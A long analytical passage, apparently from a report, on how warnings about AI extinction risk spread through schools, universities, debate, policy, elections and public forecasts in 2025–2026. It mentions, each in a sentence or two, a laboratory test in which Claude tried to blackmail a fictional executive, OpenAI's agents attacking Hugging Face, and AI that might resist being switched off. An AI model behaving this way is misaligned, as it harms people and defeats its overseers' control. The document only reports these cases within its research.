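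On the usual schedule, the association published those options in June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The first official debate topic that could cover the attack, or the warnings that followed, is probably the Public Forum topic for the 2027 national tournament, because the association won't announce its options until April. Students in extemporaneous speaking, who answer questions about current events, can discuss both sooner.

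### What AI literacy frameworks include

Many students who never enter a debate tournament will have some lessons on AI. International bodies and governments have written AI literacy frameworks, which list what students should know about AI and be able to do with it. The OECD and the European Commission published a draft for primary and secondary schools in May 2025. It covers four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and designing it. UNESCO's 2024 framework for students groups 12 competencies under human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and system design.

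None of these headings refers to AGI, a timeline or losing control of AI. The closest is UNESCO's competency on human agency, which teaches students that people direct AI and that its creators' choices affect everyone else. A student could master this without hearing that an AI system might resist being switched off. A sentence about long-term danger would fit easily under ethics in either framework, but teachers and publishers probably plan lessons from the list of competencies, so a passing mention in the background text would have little effect.

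The US federal government has mostly framed AI education as preparation for work and for competition with other countries. President Trump's executive order of April 2025, which aimed to keep America ahead, created a task force and a national AI contest for students.

States write their own guidance. Curran and Goo (2025) reported that around 26 states had official policies or guidance on AI in schools. By September 2026 at least 37 did, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026), though the two counts may use different rules. The newspaper also reported that there was no single definition of AI literacy and no consensus on how to teach it. In July 2026, the Illinois State Board of Education's *ISBE Releases Statewide Guidance on Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2026) described the state's framework as putting the relationship between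 teachers and students first.

New York City's new lessons for high-school students are more specific. According to Anews' *New York City bans AI use for students through 8th grade* (2026), they consist of two 45-minute modules on what AI is and isn't, its biases and risks, ethics, and its effects on careers and skills. The risks could include extinction, but all of these topics must fit into 90 minutes. CBS News' *LA Unified School District examines future of AI in education* reports that Los Angeles officials are planning a curriculum for all grades that explains AI without requiring students to use it.

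Present harms also have an advantage in the classroom because students can see them for themselves. Harvard Gazette's *‘Deskilling’ is bad. This is worse* (2026) describes a test in which the education researchers Stephanie Smith Budhai and Marie Heath asked AI to recommend books for Black and for white high-school students. The lists for Black students contained far more books about crime and poverty. A class could repeat this test in ten minutes. Budhai also worries about "never-skilling", in which students who get every topic sentence from a chatbot never learn to write one. Teachers can see signs of this in the work they mark.

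A teacher can't demonstrate AI escaping human control. The nearest substitute is a laboratory test, such as one in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive, and students would first need to know why researchers set it up and how artificial it was. This makes the subject harder to teach but not impossible, since schools teach nuclear war and climate change without demonstrating either.

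### University courses and student groups

University lecturers have more freedom, because they can usually choose their own readings and propose new courses without asking a state board. In autumn 2025, for example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also works at OpenAI, taught a course on AI safety at Harvard.

Lecturers who want a ready-made syllabus can use *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. It is free online. Hendrycks covers AI systems that escape human control alongside deliberate misuse, accidents and pressure from competitors, so his readers get the last link of the narrative directly. He organised the risks by cause, so the book won't go out of date if AGI doesn't arrive by a particular year.

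BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, teaches people outside universities. Its participants read about AI safety online and discuss the readings in small groups with a facilitator. The course began as "AGI Safety Fundamentals", with a reading list by the researcher Richard Ngo, and BlueDot later renamed it "AI Safety Fundamentals". Student groups at Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other universities have run similar discussion groups. In these groups, a student hears the argument from several people week after week, and in threshold models such repetition can make a person more likely to accept an idea.

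BlueDot reports thousands of alumni. Completing a course takes much more effort than signing a petition, so these numbers are good evidence of action. But people who apply for a course on AI safety are often worried already, which makes the numbers poor evidence of persuasion. When BlueDot has more good applicants than places, it could measure persuasion by choosing among them by lottery and asking both those admitted and those turned away the same questions a year later.

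Open Philanthropy has funded BlueDot, the Center for AI Safety and many of the people who run student groups. In July 2023 the Washington Post reported on this money in an article about the fear of an AI apocalypse at elite universities such as Stanford. As with policy fellows, the objection is that a few donors may have decided which dangers ambitious young people hear about first. This objection is weaker for a course like Barak's, which students take for credit in an ordinary department. Students can also leave a club at any time, but they may not know that a donor pays its organiser. They also don't have an even choice between causes if one has a paid organiser at their university and the others rely on volunteers.

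### From a day to several years

These routes run at very different speeds.

| Route | Who has to agree | Time from proposal to classroom |
|---|---|---|
| News article in a lesson | One teacher | A day |
| Los Angeles block on student AI use | Senior administrators | About two months |
| National debate topic | A committee, then voters | About nine months |
| Florida's rules on AI in schools | A task force, the state board, then every district | About three years |
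| OECD test of AI literacy | Participating governments | About four years |

The Los Angeles figure is the time between a school board vote on screen time in June 2026 and the start of term in mid-August. Florida created its task force in 2024, and its districts have until July 2027 to adopt policies. The OECD plans to test 15-year-olds on media and AI literacy in 2029, four years after the draft framework.

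The slower routes need more people to agree, and their results apply to more people. A teacher who uses a poor article wastes an hour for one class, but a state standard affects thousands of teachers who need training and materials, so officials have good reason to consult widely. Even after consultation, adoption can take decades, as it did with climate change.

AI reached classrooms before the rules about it did. In Edutopia's *Justin Reich on Making Purposeful Decisions About Generative AI in Your School* (2025), Reich, who studies teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, points out that schools never decided to buy it, and students simply had it. Officials therefore had to spend the first years after ChatGPT's release on cheating and privacy, and put off arguments about future systems.

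Arguments that reach the classroom slowly also tend to lose their dates. A committee that writes in 2025 for students in 2029 can't recommend a scenario about 2027, however plausible its members find it. Several years of review are likely to leave only the part of the argument that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. A teacher who brings in last week's newspaper can teach the timeline as well, but may also pass on the reporter's mistakes about it.

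### The warnings of September 2026

Articles for teachers about the AI apocalypse usually end up discussing learning. *No, AI Won't Destroy Education. But We Should Be Skeptical* (Langreo, August 2023) began with headlines such as "How Could A.I. Destroy Humanity?" and used them to argue for teaching students how to learn. Three years later, the North Carolina radio station WFAE introduced its programme *The potential risks of generative AI in education* with the attack on Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay. The programme then moved on to a report whose main concern was that AI disrupts students' deeper thinking.

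Education Week, the main American newspaper for schools, published *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?* on 22 September 2026. Klein (2026) suggested that "panic-inducing" headlines might lead schools to pause and review AI more carefully. In the article, Reich argued for teaching students about the harms AI is already causing, and the learning scientist Jeremy Roschelle predicted more bans and pauses.

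Teachers can demonstrate what Reich advises, and students can act on it the same day. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a lesson on extinction wouldn't make students care less about bias or cheating, but it would take time that a teacher could spend on those topics. The argument for teaching about extinction is that students will see the headlines anyway, and if a teacher ignores them, students will get their explanation from videos.

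By the time Klein's article appeared, three large school systems had restricted AI:

- New York City banned generative AI tools for students up to eighth grade for one year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total, according to an announcement from the NYC Mayor's Office (2026). High schools can use AI in a few supervised pilot programmes.
- Los Angeles blocked generative AI for students of all ages on school devices. Administrators did this on their own authority, and members of the school board learned of it at a public meeting on 2 September, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026).
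- Florida's state board voted to require parents' consent before students use AI in class. Districts must offer a comparable alternative without AI, according to CBS News' *Florida Board of Education passes AI rules for K-12 schools*.

### Did fear of extinction cause the restrictions?

The dates rule out the simplest explanation, that schools were reacting to the September warnings.

| Date | Schools | AI news |
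|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Campaigners petition New York's mayor-elect for a two-year moratorium | |
| 9 June 2026 | 29 of New York's 51 council members ask for a pause | |
| June | Los Angeles school board votes to limit screen time | |
| 22 June | Date set for Florida's workshop on its AI rules | |
| 11–13 July | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Mid-August | Los Angeles students return to school with AI blocked | |
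| 2 September | New York announces its ban, and Los Angeles discloses its own | |
| 8–12 September | | Coxon resigns and Amodei publishes his essay |
| 16 September | Florida's board approves its rules | |

New York and Los Angeles acted before Coxon resigned. Florida's vote came eight days after his resignation, but Hoodline's *Florida Schools Scramble As State Orders AI Crackdown In Classrooms* (2026) reported the workshop in early June, and News From The States described the proposed rules in August. The July attack is harder to rule out as an influence, because it happened before either city announced its decision. It could have hardened officials' views, but it can't have started the campaigns, which were already months old.

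Haimson's New York petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, cites student privacy, cognitive skills, creativity, critical thinking and the environment as reasons for the moratorium. New York City Public Schools (2026) released guidance on AI for its staff in March. In their letter, quoted by ArcaMax, the council members called the draft guidance flawed and asked for an immediate pause, except for lessons about the risks of using AI, until the city had rigorous protections.

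Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave similar reasons when he announced the ban. He told reporters that children need teachers and human connection, and that he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits younger students, apart from research AI companies had paid for (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). He also promised that technology companies would not mine children's data (Education Week, *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*, 2026). In Los Angeles, the arguments before the board's AI committee were about critical thinking, creativity and the ability to solve problems without help (La Nación, *Los Ángeles prohíbe el uso de la IA en las escuelas*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, promised that machines would not displace teachers (Tampa Bay 28, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*).

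Politicians don't always give their real reasons, and a mayor who feared extinction might talk to parents about homework instead, so it is useful to check the stated reasons against the details of the rules. New York's ban stops at eighth grade, and teachers in both cities can still use AI, including to mark work in Los Angeles. Those exceptions make sense if the worry is about young children who haven't yet learned to think for themselves, but not if the aim is to protect against a system that could escape human control. Keeping chatbots out of a third-grade classroom also wouldn't stop a company from building such a system.

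A Florida rule requires that school staff be able to disable an AI product immediately without the supplier's help. The rule applies to classroom software and appears among rules on student data and on chatbots that imitate friendship. A researcher might still mistake it for a sign of the AI risk narrative, because it resembles the off switch that safety advocates want AI companies to build. The requirement to train teachers in "AI risks" is just as ambiguous, so both rank lowest on the ladder of evidence.

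Dislike of screens explains more of the restrictions on AI in schools than fear of catastrophe does. New York State had already banned phones in schools, and the Los Angeles policy grew out of limits on computers and YouTube. Education Week's *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (2026) places Florida's rules in the same movement and quotes Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor, who warned that banning AI would not end parents' complaints about other technology. RAND surveys in 2025 found that 61% of parents thought more use of AI would harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of school district leaders. That gap gave parents a reason to organise well before the news covered claims that AI could end the world.

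Some evidence does point to a more general alarm. Michael Mulgrew, who leads New York's main teachers' union, said parents were upset because all they heard about AI were "horror stories" (Engadget's *NYC bans the use of generative AI tools in public schools*). In Florida, a mother told a local television station that what she saw on TV was a little scary and people needed control over AI "before it gets out of hand" (WSVN's *‘It sets Florida apart’*). Neither mentioned extinction, and the horror stories may equally have been about chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. But a parent frightened of AI for any reason is easier to recruit to a campaign against it, so the extinction headlines may have added some support for such campaigns without supplying any of their arguments.

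Critics of the restrictions also describe them as a product of fear. Jean-Claude Brizard, who has run school systems in Chicago and Rochester and now leads the education non-profit Digital Promise, told Education Week that New York's ban felt like a "knee-jerk reaction". He expects children from richer families to learn to use AI at home while poorer children fall behind. Casap's *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* compares the backlash to vaccine refusal. His main example is New Mexico, where officials had to defend an AI tool that checks young children's reading. The state has been under a court order since 2018 to do better by its most disadvantaged students. Casap used to promote Google's products to schools, so he isn't a neutral judge of what counts as panic. But a ban that also stops a useful reading test harms students, and campaigners focused on chatbots may not have considered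 that.

Roschelle's prediction of more bans may well come true, but later bans will be harder to interpret because any school board that votes after September 2026 will include people who have seen both the extinction headlines and the New York ban. Pressure against bans is also growing. Google announced in November that it would cut off search for students at schools that don't allow its AI tools, according to WFAE. Many school boards record public comments at their meetings. Because a count of bans alone wouldn't show which fear was behind them, researchers could also count how many speakers raise extinction and how many raise learning or privacy, and check whether the mix changed after September.

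### What students say, and what some of them do

In 2024, four Harvard undergraduates surveyed 326 fellow students for a paper called *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*. Half of the respondents were concerned that AI would hurt their job prospects, and half worried that it would increase inequality. Forty percent agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Over half wanted Harvard to offer more classes on AI's future effects.

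The extinction question used almost the same words as the 2023 statement and has the same limitation, since a student can agree that a risk deserves priority and still consider it very unlikely. Even a random sample of 326 students would give the 40% figure a margin of error of about five percentage points. This sample probably wasn't random, because students with strong opinions on AI have more reason to answer a survey about it. Members of Harvard's AI safety student group were among the authors, which may also have affected who heard about the survey.

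Jobs were still the more common worry in a newer and broader poll. In November 2025, Harvard's Institute of Politics surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29, and 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. This figure can't be compared directly with the 2024 one, because most respondents were not Harvard students and the question was different. National polls also show that younger Americans are more likely than older ones to pick AI as a cause of extinction, but they don't separate students from others of the same age. Repeating the 2024 questionnaire word for word with a random sample of Harvard students would be a cheap way to learn whether their views have changed.

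In August 2025, Forbes reported that a few students had left Harvard or MIT because of AGI. One had taken permanent leave from MIT because she was afraid she might not live to graduate, and was working as a writer at the Center for AI Safety. Another had left Harvard for a job in AI safety research. A Harvard graduate who had co-written the 2024 survey argued that if AI is going to automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at university leaves you one less year to work.

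These stories show that some people take short timelines seriously enough to change their lives, but not how many. Leaving a degree is stronger evidence of belief than a poll answer. But the students Forbes described had also found jobs in AI safety, and students have long left elite universities for work that seemed too good to postpone. A university could better estimate how many students leave because of short timelines by adding a question about AI to its leave-of-absence form. The question would have to distinguish students who have an AI job from those who don't expect to have time for a degree, since only the second reason depends on the timeline.

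### How to measure what teachers teach

Arguments about AI risk probably reach the most students through ordinary teachers who choose to spend part of a lesson on AI. Counts of state policies and course alumni miss these lessons, but two studies would measure them.

Researchers could draw a random sample of universities and collect the syllabuses of all their introductory courses in AI, ethics and public policy. They would record whether each course covers AGI or loss of control, how many weeks it spends on them, which texts it assigns and whether any are by critics. Open Syllabus, a database of millions of syllabuses, could show how often a single book, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, has been assigned over time since 2014. Syllabuses list what lecturers assign, which overstates what students read.

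Most school lessons leave no public record, so researchers would have to ask teachers what they taught. The first question should be open: "In the past month, what have you taught about AI, if anything?" The survey should show a list of topics, including cheating, bias, jobs and loss of control, only after teachers have answered that question. Teachers who see the list first will tend to recall lessons that fit it, and some will claim to have covered a topic because it seems important. Researchers should also ask what prompted the lesson, with separate answer options for the news, a student's question and an official requirement.

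Such a survey wouldn't need to be very large. If 2% of teachers had covered loss of control, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. If the true share then doubled to 4%, a second survey of the same size would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the rise. Repeating the survey every September and February would also show whether lessons prompted by alarming news in the autumn continued after the coverage stopped.

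## Rival accounts, missed dates and organised opposition

In the epidemic models, sceptics slow an idea by winning people over before its advocates reach them. This is easier when sceptics have a rival account that people can retell. The most developed one comes from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor.

### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* was published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. It describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. It also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

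"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates AI methods, the applications that companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, each of which moves at its own pace. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. They also expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, with people spending more and more of their working time supervising it. They think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is an incoherent idea, so they reject forecasts of a takeoff and loss of control as well as the dates attached to them. They favour policies that make society better able to absorb shocks, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

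In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor called their earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, the most influential thing either of them had done. They renamed their newsletter after it and are expanding it into a book for 2027.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that adoption will be slow and that control is enough without giving AI the right goals. The main disagreement is about whether AI will start improving itself within two to ten years. I think this is the best reply to them, because the pace at which hospitals and law firms adopt AI is weak evidence of the pace inside an AI company. Anthropic's figures on its own automated research suggest that the pace there is fast. But an August 2026 essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's list, *At a glance*, reports, from two case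 studies, that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though this may soon change.

The two sides may also be answering different questions. *ai is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. It objects that this isn't the main question, and adds that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have failed or soon will. Failed predictions matter here because Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions so that people could check whether AI was behaving like a normal technology.

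### Where extinction probabilities come from

In September 2026, when newspapers were quoting researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted a July 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. Its best-known line, already in the original, is that forecasters of extinction draw on no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that would make their hunches better than anyone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead, and Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress.

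They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- Past cases. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from earlier crashes, but nothing like extinction from AI has happened before.
- A reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit and how frequency falls with size. No comparable model exists for AI.
- The forecaster's judgement, backed by a track record.

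Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the middle half of AI experts put the risk by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

Track records can't settle who is right. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that the better forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another. They assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, as people do in tournaments, roughly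 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still far more than anyone makes in a lifetime.

This is a good argument against treating 10% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is low, because the same lack of evidence makes an estimate of one in a million just as hard to defend. A government that does nothing is also acting on a guess. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown's CSET, Lohn (2026) accepts that there is little empirical evidence but thinks expert judgement may be the best available, and recommends supplementing it with other ways of handling uncertainty.

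The central disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This principle is a strong objection to banning openly available models, but a much weaker one to making a few large companies report their accidents, since reporting is a small burden and produces some of the missing evidence.

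Criticism can also spread a forecast. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) interviews the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who considers such predictions guesses, but readers see the number in the headline first. Sceptics could also pass on the idea in the model of how Feynman diagrams spread.

### Present harms and the companies' motives

The case for concentrating on present harms doesn't depend on anyone's view of superintelligence. Biased decisions and deepfakes have identifiable victims, and governments already know some remedies. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, also complains that reporters treat people in the industry as the experts on AI and put its critics in a "sceptics box".

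One reply is that, in the survey experiments, reading about extinction didn't seem to make people care much less about present harms. A better one is that governments usually act before anyone is harmed, as when they license reactors and medicines. They also tend to spend too little on rare disasters even when the evidence is good, a point Narayanan and Kapoor make themselves in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*. In 2019, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and put the cost of preparing at a dollar or two per person a year in most countries. Governments mostly ignored the recommendations of panels like the one that wrote it, both before and after COVID-19.

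Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, goes further and accuses AI executives of talking up future catastrophes so that documented harms look small and only the makers of AI seem able to control it. He is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. He says this reverses the strategy of cigarette executives, who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. His main example is Ursula von der Leyen, who echoed the extinction statement in September 2023, praised American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and afterwards pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. He thinks AI executives probably noticed that the story worked, rather than agreeing on it in secret.

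If AI companies warn of extinction to get favourable rules, they should support laws about catastrophic risk, preferably ones that hurt their rivals. The companies split over one such bill, California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Company | Position on catastrophic risk | What it or its leaders backed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its chief executive signed the 2023 extinction statement | Lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024; its president funds a campaign for light regulation |
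| Anthropic | Its chief executive signed the statement and still warns | Gave SB 1047 qualified support after amendments, endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and funds a campaign for more oversight |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies | Marc Andreessen calls the fears overblown | Opposed SB 1047; its founders fund the campaign for light regulation |
| Meta | None of its leaders signed | Opposed SB 1047 |

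The accusation does not describe the whole industry, since much of the money for light regulation comes from people who dismiss the danger. It fits OpenAI best, because its chief executive warned about the future while the company sought lighter rules for its current products. But OpenAI also fought the bill that talk of extinction produced, which a company using such talk to obtain a law would not be expected to do. Anthropic did support such legislation, and large companies can more easily afford to comply than small ones. But most of SB 53's duties apply only to the largest developers, so it does little to keep start-ups out.

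Some suspected motives can't be tested by looking at what companies lobby for. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who testified to the Senate in 2023, thinks talk of imminent AGI helps companies raise money, which they could do without any new rules. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions the opposite suspicion, that executives who call for a slower pace want to spend less on a race that none of them can win. Narayanan and Kapoor think people overlook the simpler possibility that the warnings are sincere but wrong.

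### The postponement of November 2025

In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress had been somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He added that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication, and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

Marcus responded with an article, *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. In the spring he had called the scenario a work of fiction, and he now wrote that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a fantasy. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled.

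Marcus overstated his case in two places. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't come this decade, but someone whose central estimate is around 2030 gives it a roughly even chance by then. He also offered little evidence that *AI 2027* had shaped national policy, beyond its talking points reappearing in Washington, which is the lowest level of influence. JD Vance had read the scenario, but he had dismissed concerns about safety before it came out.

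The authors replied, correctly, that 2027 had been their most likely year and not their median, and added the note saying so to the scenario's website. But they had also chosen to put that year in the title. Authors who title a forecast with its most likely year, when the median is later, should expect readers to call it wrong more often than not, even if its probabilities are sensible.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then moved their estimates earlier in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, which estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. Anyone who stopped following the subject in November would have missed this, since a postponed scenario is easier to put in a headline than a median that has moved twice.

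Ten months after Marcus's article, KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) described the argument about extinction as reaching a crescendo following Jacob Coxon's resignation. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus still disagreed about the timing and thought Coxon was exaggerating, but even after the date was revised he called the account "disconcerting (and plausible)".

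So a missed date doesn't stop a warning from spreading, at least when new events keep arriving, but it may still do harm. Coxon and the summer's hacks might have drawn even more attention without the previous autumn's embarrassment, though nobody can know. The warning may also have lost influence with a small group that matters. Most people who heard about Coxon had probably never followed the authors' timelines, but Krishnan had, and he was advising a president who later called the danger a hoax. In November 2025 the year 2027 hadn't begun, so the real test will come in January 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived and every newspaper can see that the year in the title has passed.

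By then, people will have other dates to check. According to Prospect, Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. The Irish Times reported the chance as more than 10% by 2030. If Prospect has the wording right, somebody combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability, and Hubinger's forecast, which runs to 2036, will look wrong in 2030.

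### What the political committees bought

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future got most of its money from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

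Neither network said much about extinction in its statements of purpose. Leading the Future told Fox News that it wanted a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. Public First described its concern as the effect of AI on "kids, workers, consumers, and the American economy", according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). Jobs and children were also the themes that did best in the message tests, so Public First, the side closest to the AI risk narrative, may have chosen them for that reason. A voter could have seen its advertisements all year without hearing that people might lose control of AI.

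Published totals differ because they count different things. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) relies partly on the groups' own statements. Gage's *The AI factions* (2026) uses federal records of independent expenditures, which cover spending for or against particular candidates.

| Measure | For light regulation | For stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
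| Total spending (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Independent expenditures to 6 November (Gage) | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Endorsed candidates who won (NDTV Profit) | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The second row covers allied committees on both sides. In the last, two of the 48 races were still undecided.

Leading the Future's success rate is almost useless as a measure of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates had a 98% chance of winning anyway and the other ten had even odds, about 42 would be expected to win without any help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the AI and cryptocurrency committees won races their candidates would have won anyway, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

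The industry's side won its clearest victory in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Other state legislators might take his defeat as a warning, which is the main way such a committee could slow AI laws. But the victory also mobilised advocates of AI safety, and Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI's employees. In October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

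Both networks then largely stopped backing candidates directly, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry groups' change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. The exception was South Carolina, where pro-industry committees spent between $4 million and $5 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) adds that most Republicans with support from AI committees lost. Republicans were losing everywhere, though, under a president with 38% approval, so their defeats don't show that voters were punishing AI money. All 11 candidates opposed by two smaller anti-industry committees also lost, but this doesn't show it either, because a group that picks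 vulnerable targets in a landslide year can expect most of them to lose.

Winning candidates didn't always agree with their backers either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, who then publicly supported state AI laws.

### What voters were voting about

Opposition to data centres affected the elections. Of 41 local measures to restrict them, 40 passed, although the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. In an exit poll described in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor.

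Voters readily call an issue a "major factor", however. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption in CBS News' exit poll (2026). When voters in that poll had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second. On election day, as before it, more voters therefore agreed that AI matters than ranked it first.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) provides the best evidence on motives, from a survey of 1,000 American adults in August. The researchers asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, the effect on daily life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, the only category that could include much fear of catastrophe. Opponents of data centres were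 more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. A survey taken at one time can't show that the issue changed anyone's vote, because people who already disliked the president may have turned against the data centres he promoted.

This still gives legislators a reason to regulate AI, but no particular reason to regulate the danger Coxon described. A law on water use and electricity prices might satisfy most of the angry voters.

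### Executives who warn and build

After the election, an opinion piece on dossier.today, first published by the conservative site American Greatness, blamed Dario Amodei for the public's mood. Its author, who is enthusiastic about AI, argued that executives who call their technology a threat to humanity and then hurry back to selling it will lose the public's trust. He asked why they keep building it if the danger is grave. He concluded that Americans had voted against Amodei's "creepy brand" of AI and not against AI itself.

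The contradiction is real, and Anthropic's usual answer, that a cautious company at the frontier is better than leaving it to others, is hard to fit into a television interview. But the evidence in the piece doesn't establish that the warnings caused the distrust. It cites a July Gallup survey, taken before Coxon resigned and Amodei published his essay, in which only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. In the same survey, 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which would be reason enough to distrust the companies. An experiment could test the claim by showing one group a warning from an AI executive and another group the same warning from a scientist with no commercial interest in AI, then asking both how dangerous they think AI is and how much they trust the industry.

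Distrust of executives could also help the warning spread. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won easily in Georgia, told supporters on election night that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI risks human extinction. His attack on the executives also repeated their warning to his audience.

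## Forecasts of the spread and how well they have done

Most public forecasts of how far concern about AI will spread rely on Gallup's most-important-problem question. The question is convenient for settling forecasts because Gallup publishes the results nearly every month and few people dispute them. But it measures only salience, and so far forecasters have mostly expected salience to rise faster than it has.

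### The forecast for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to predict the coming year in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers. Of the 421 participants, 317 predicted what share of Americans would name "advancement of computers/technology" as the country's most important problem. The share had averaged 0.38% over the last four months of 2024. The median forecast was that it would rise to 2%, but it rose to only 0.625%.

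The exact result depends on rounding, but the forecast was much too high either way. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, ran a version of the question whose rule was to average the four most recent monthly results at the end of 2025. Gallup prints an asterisk when some people give an answer but fewer than 0.5% do. For technology, it printed an asterisk in November and 1% in December. One month at 1% and three at 0.5% average exactly 0.625%, so the organisers seem to have counted each asterisk as 0.5%. Counting each as 0.25% would have given 0.44%.

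Participants mostly came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and they were unusually worried about AI. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People this worried may overestimate how soon others will share their concern. However, they underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting that three leading companies would have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

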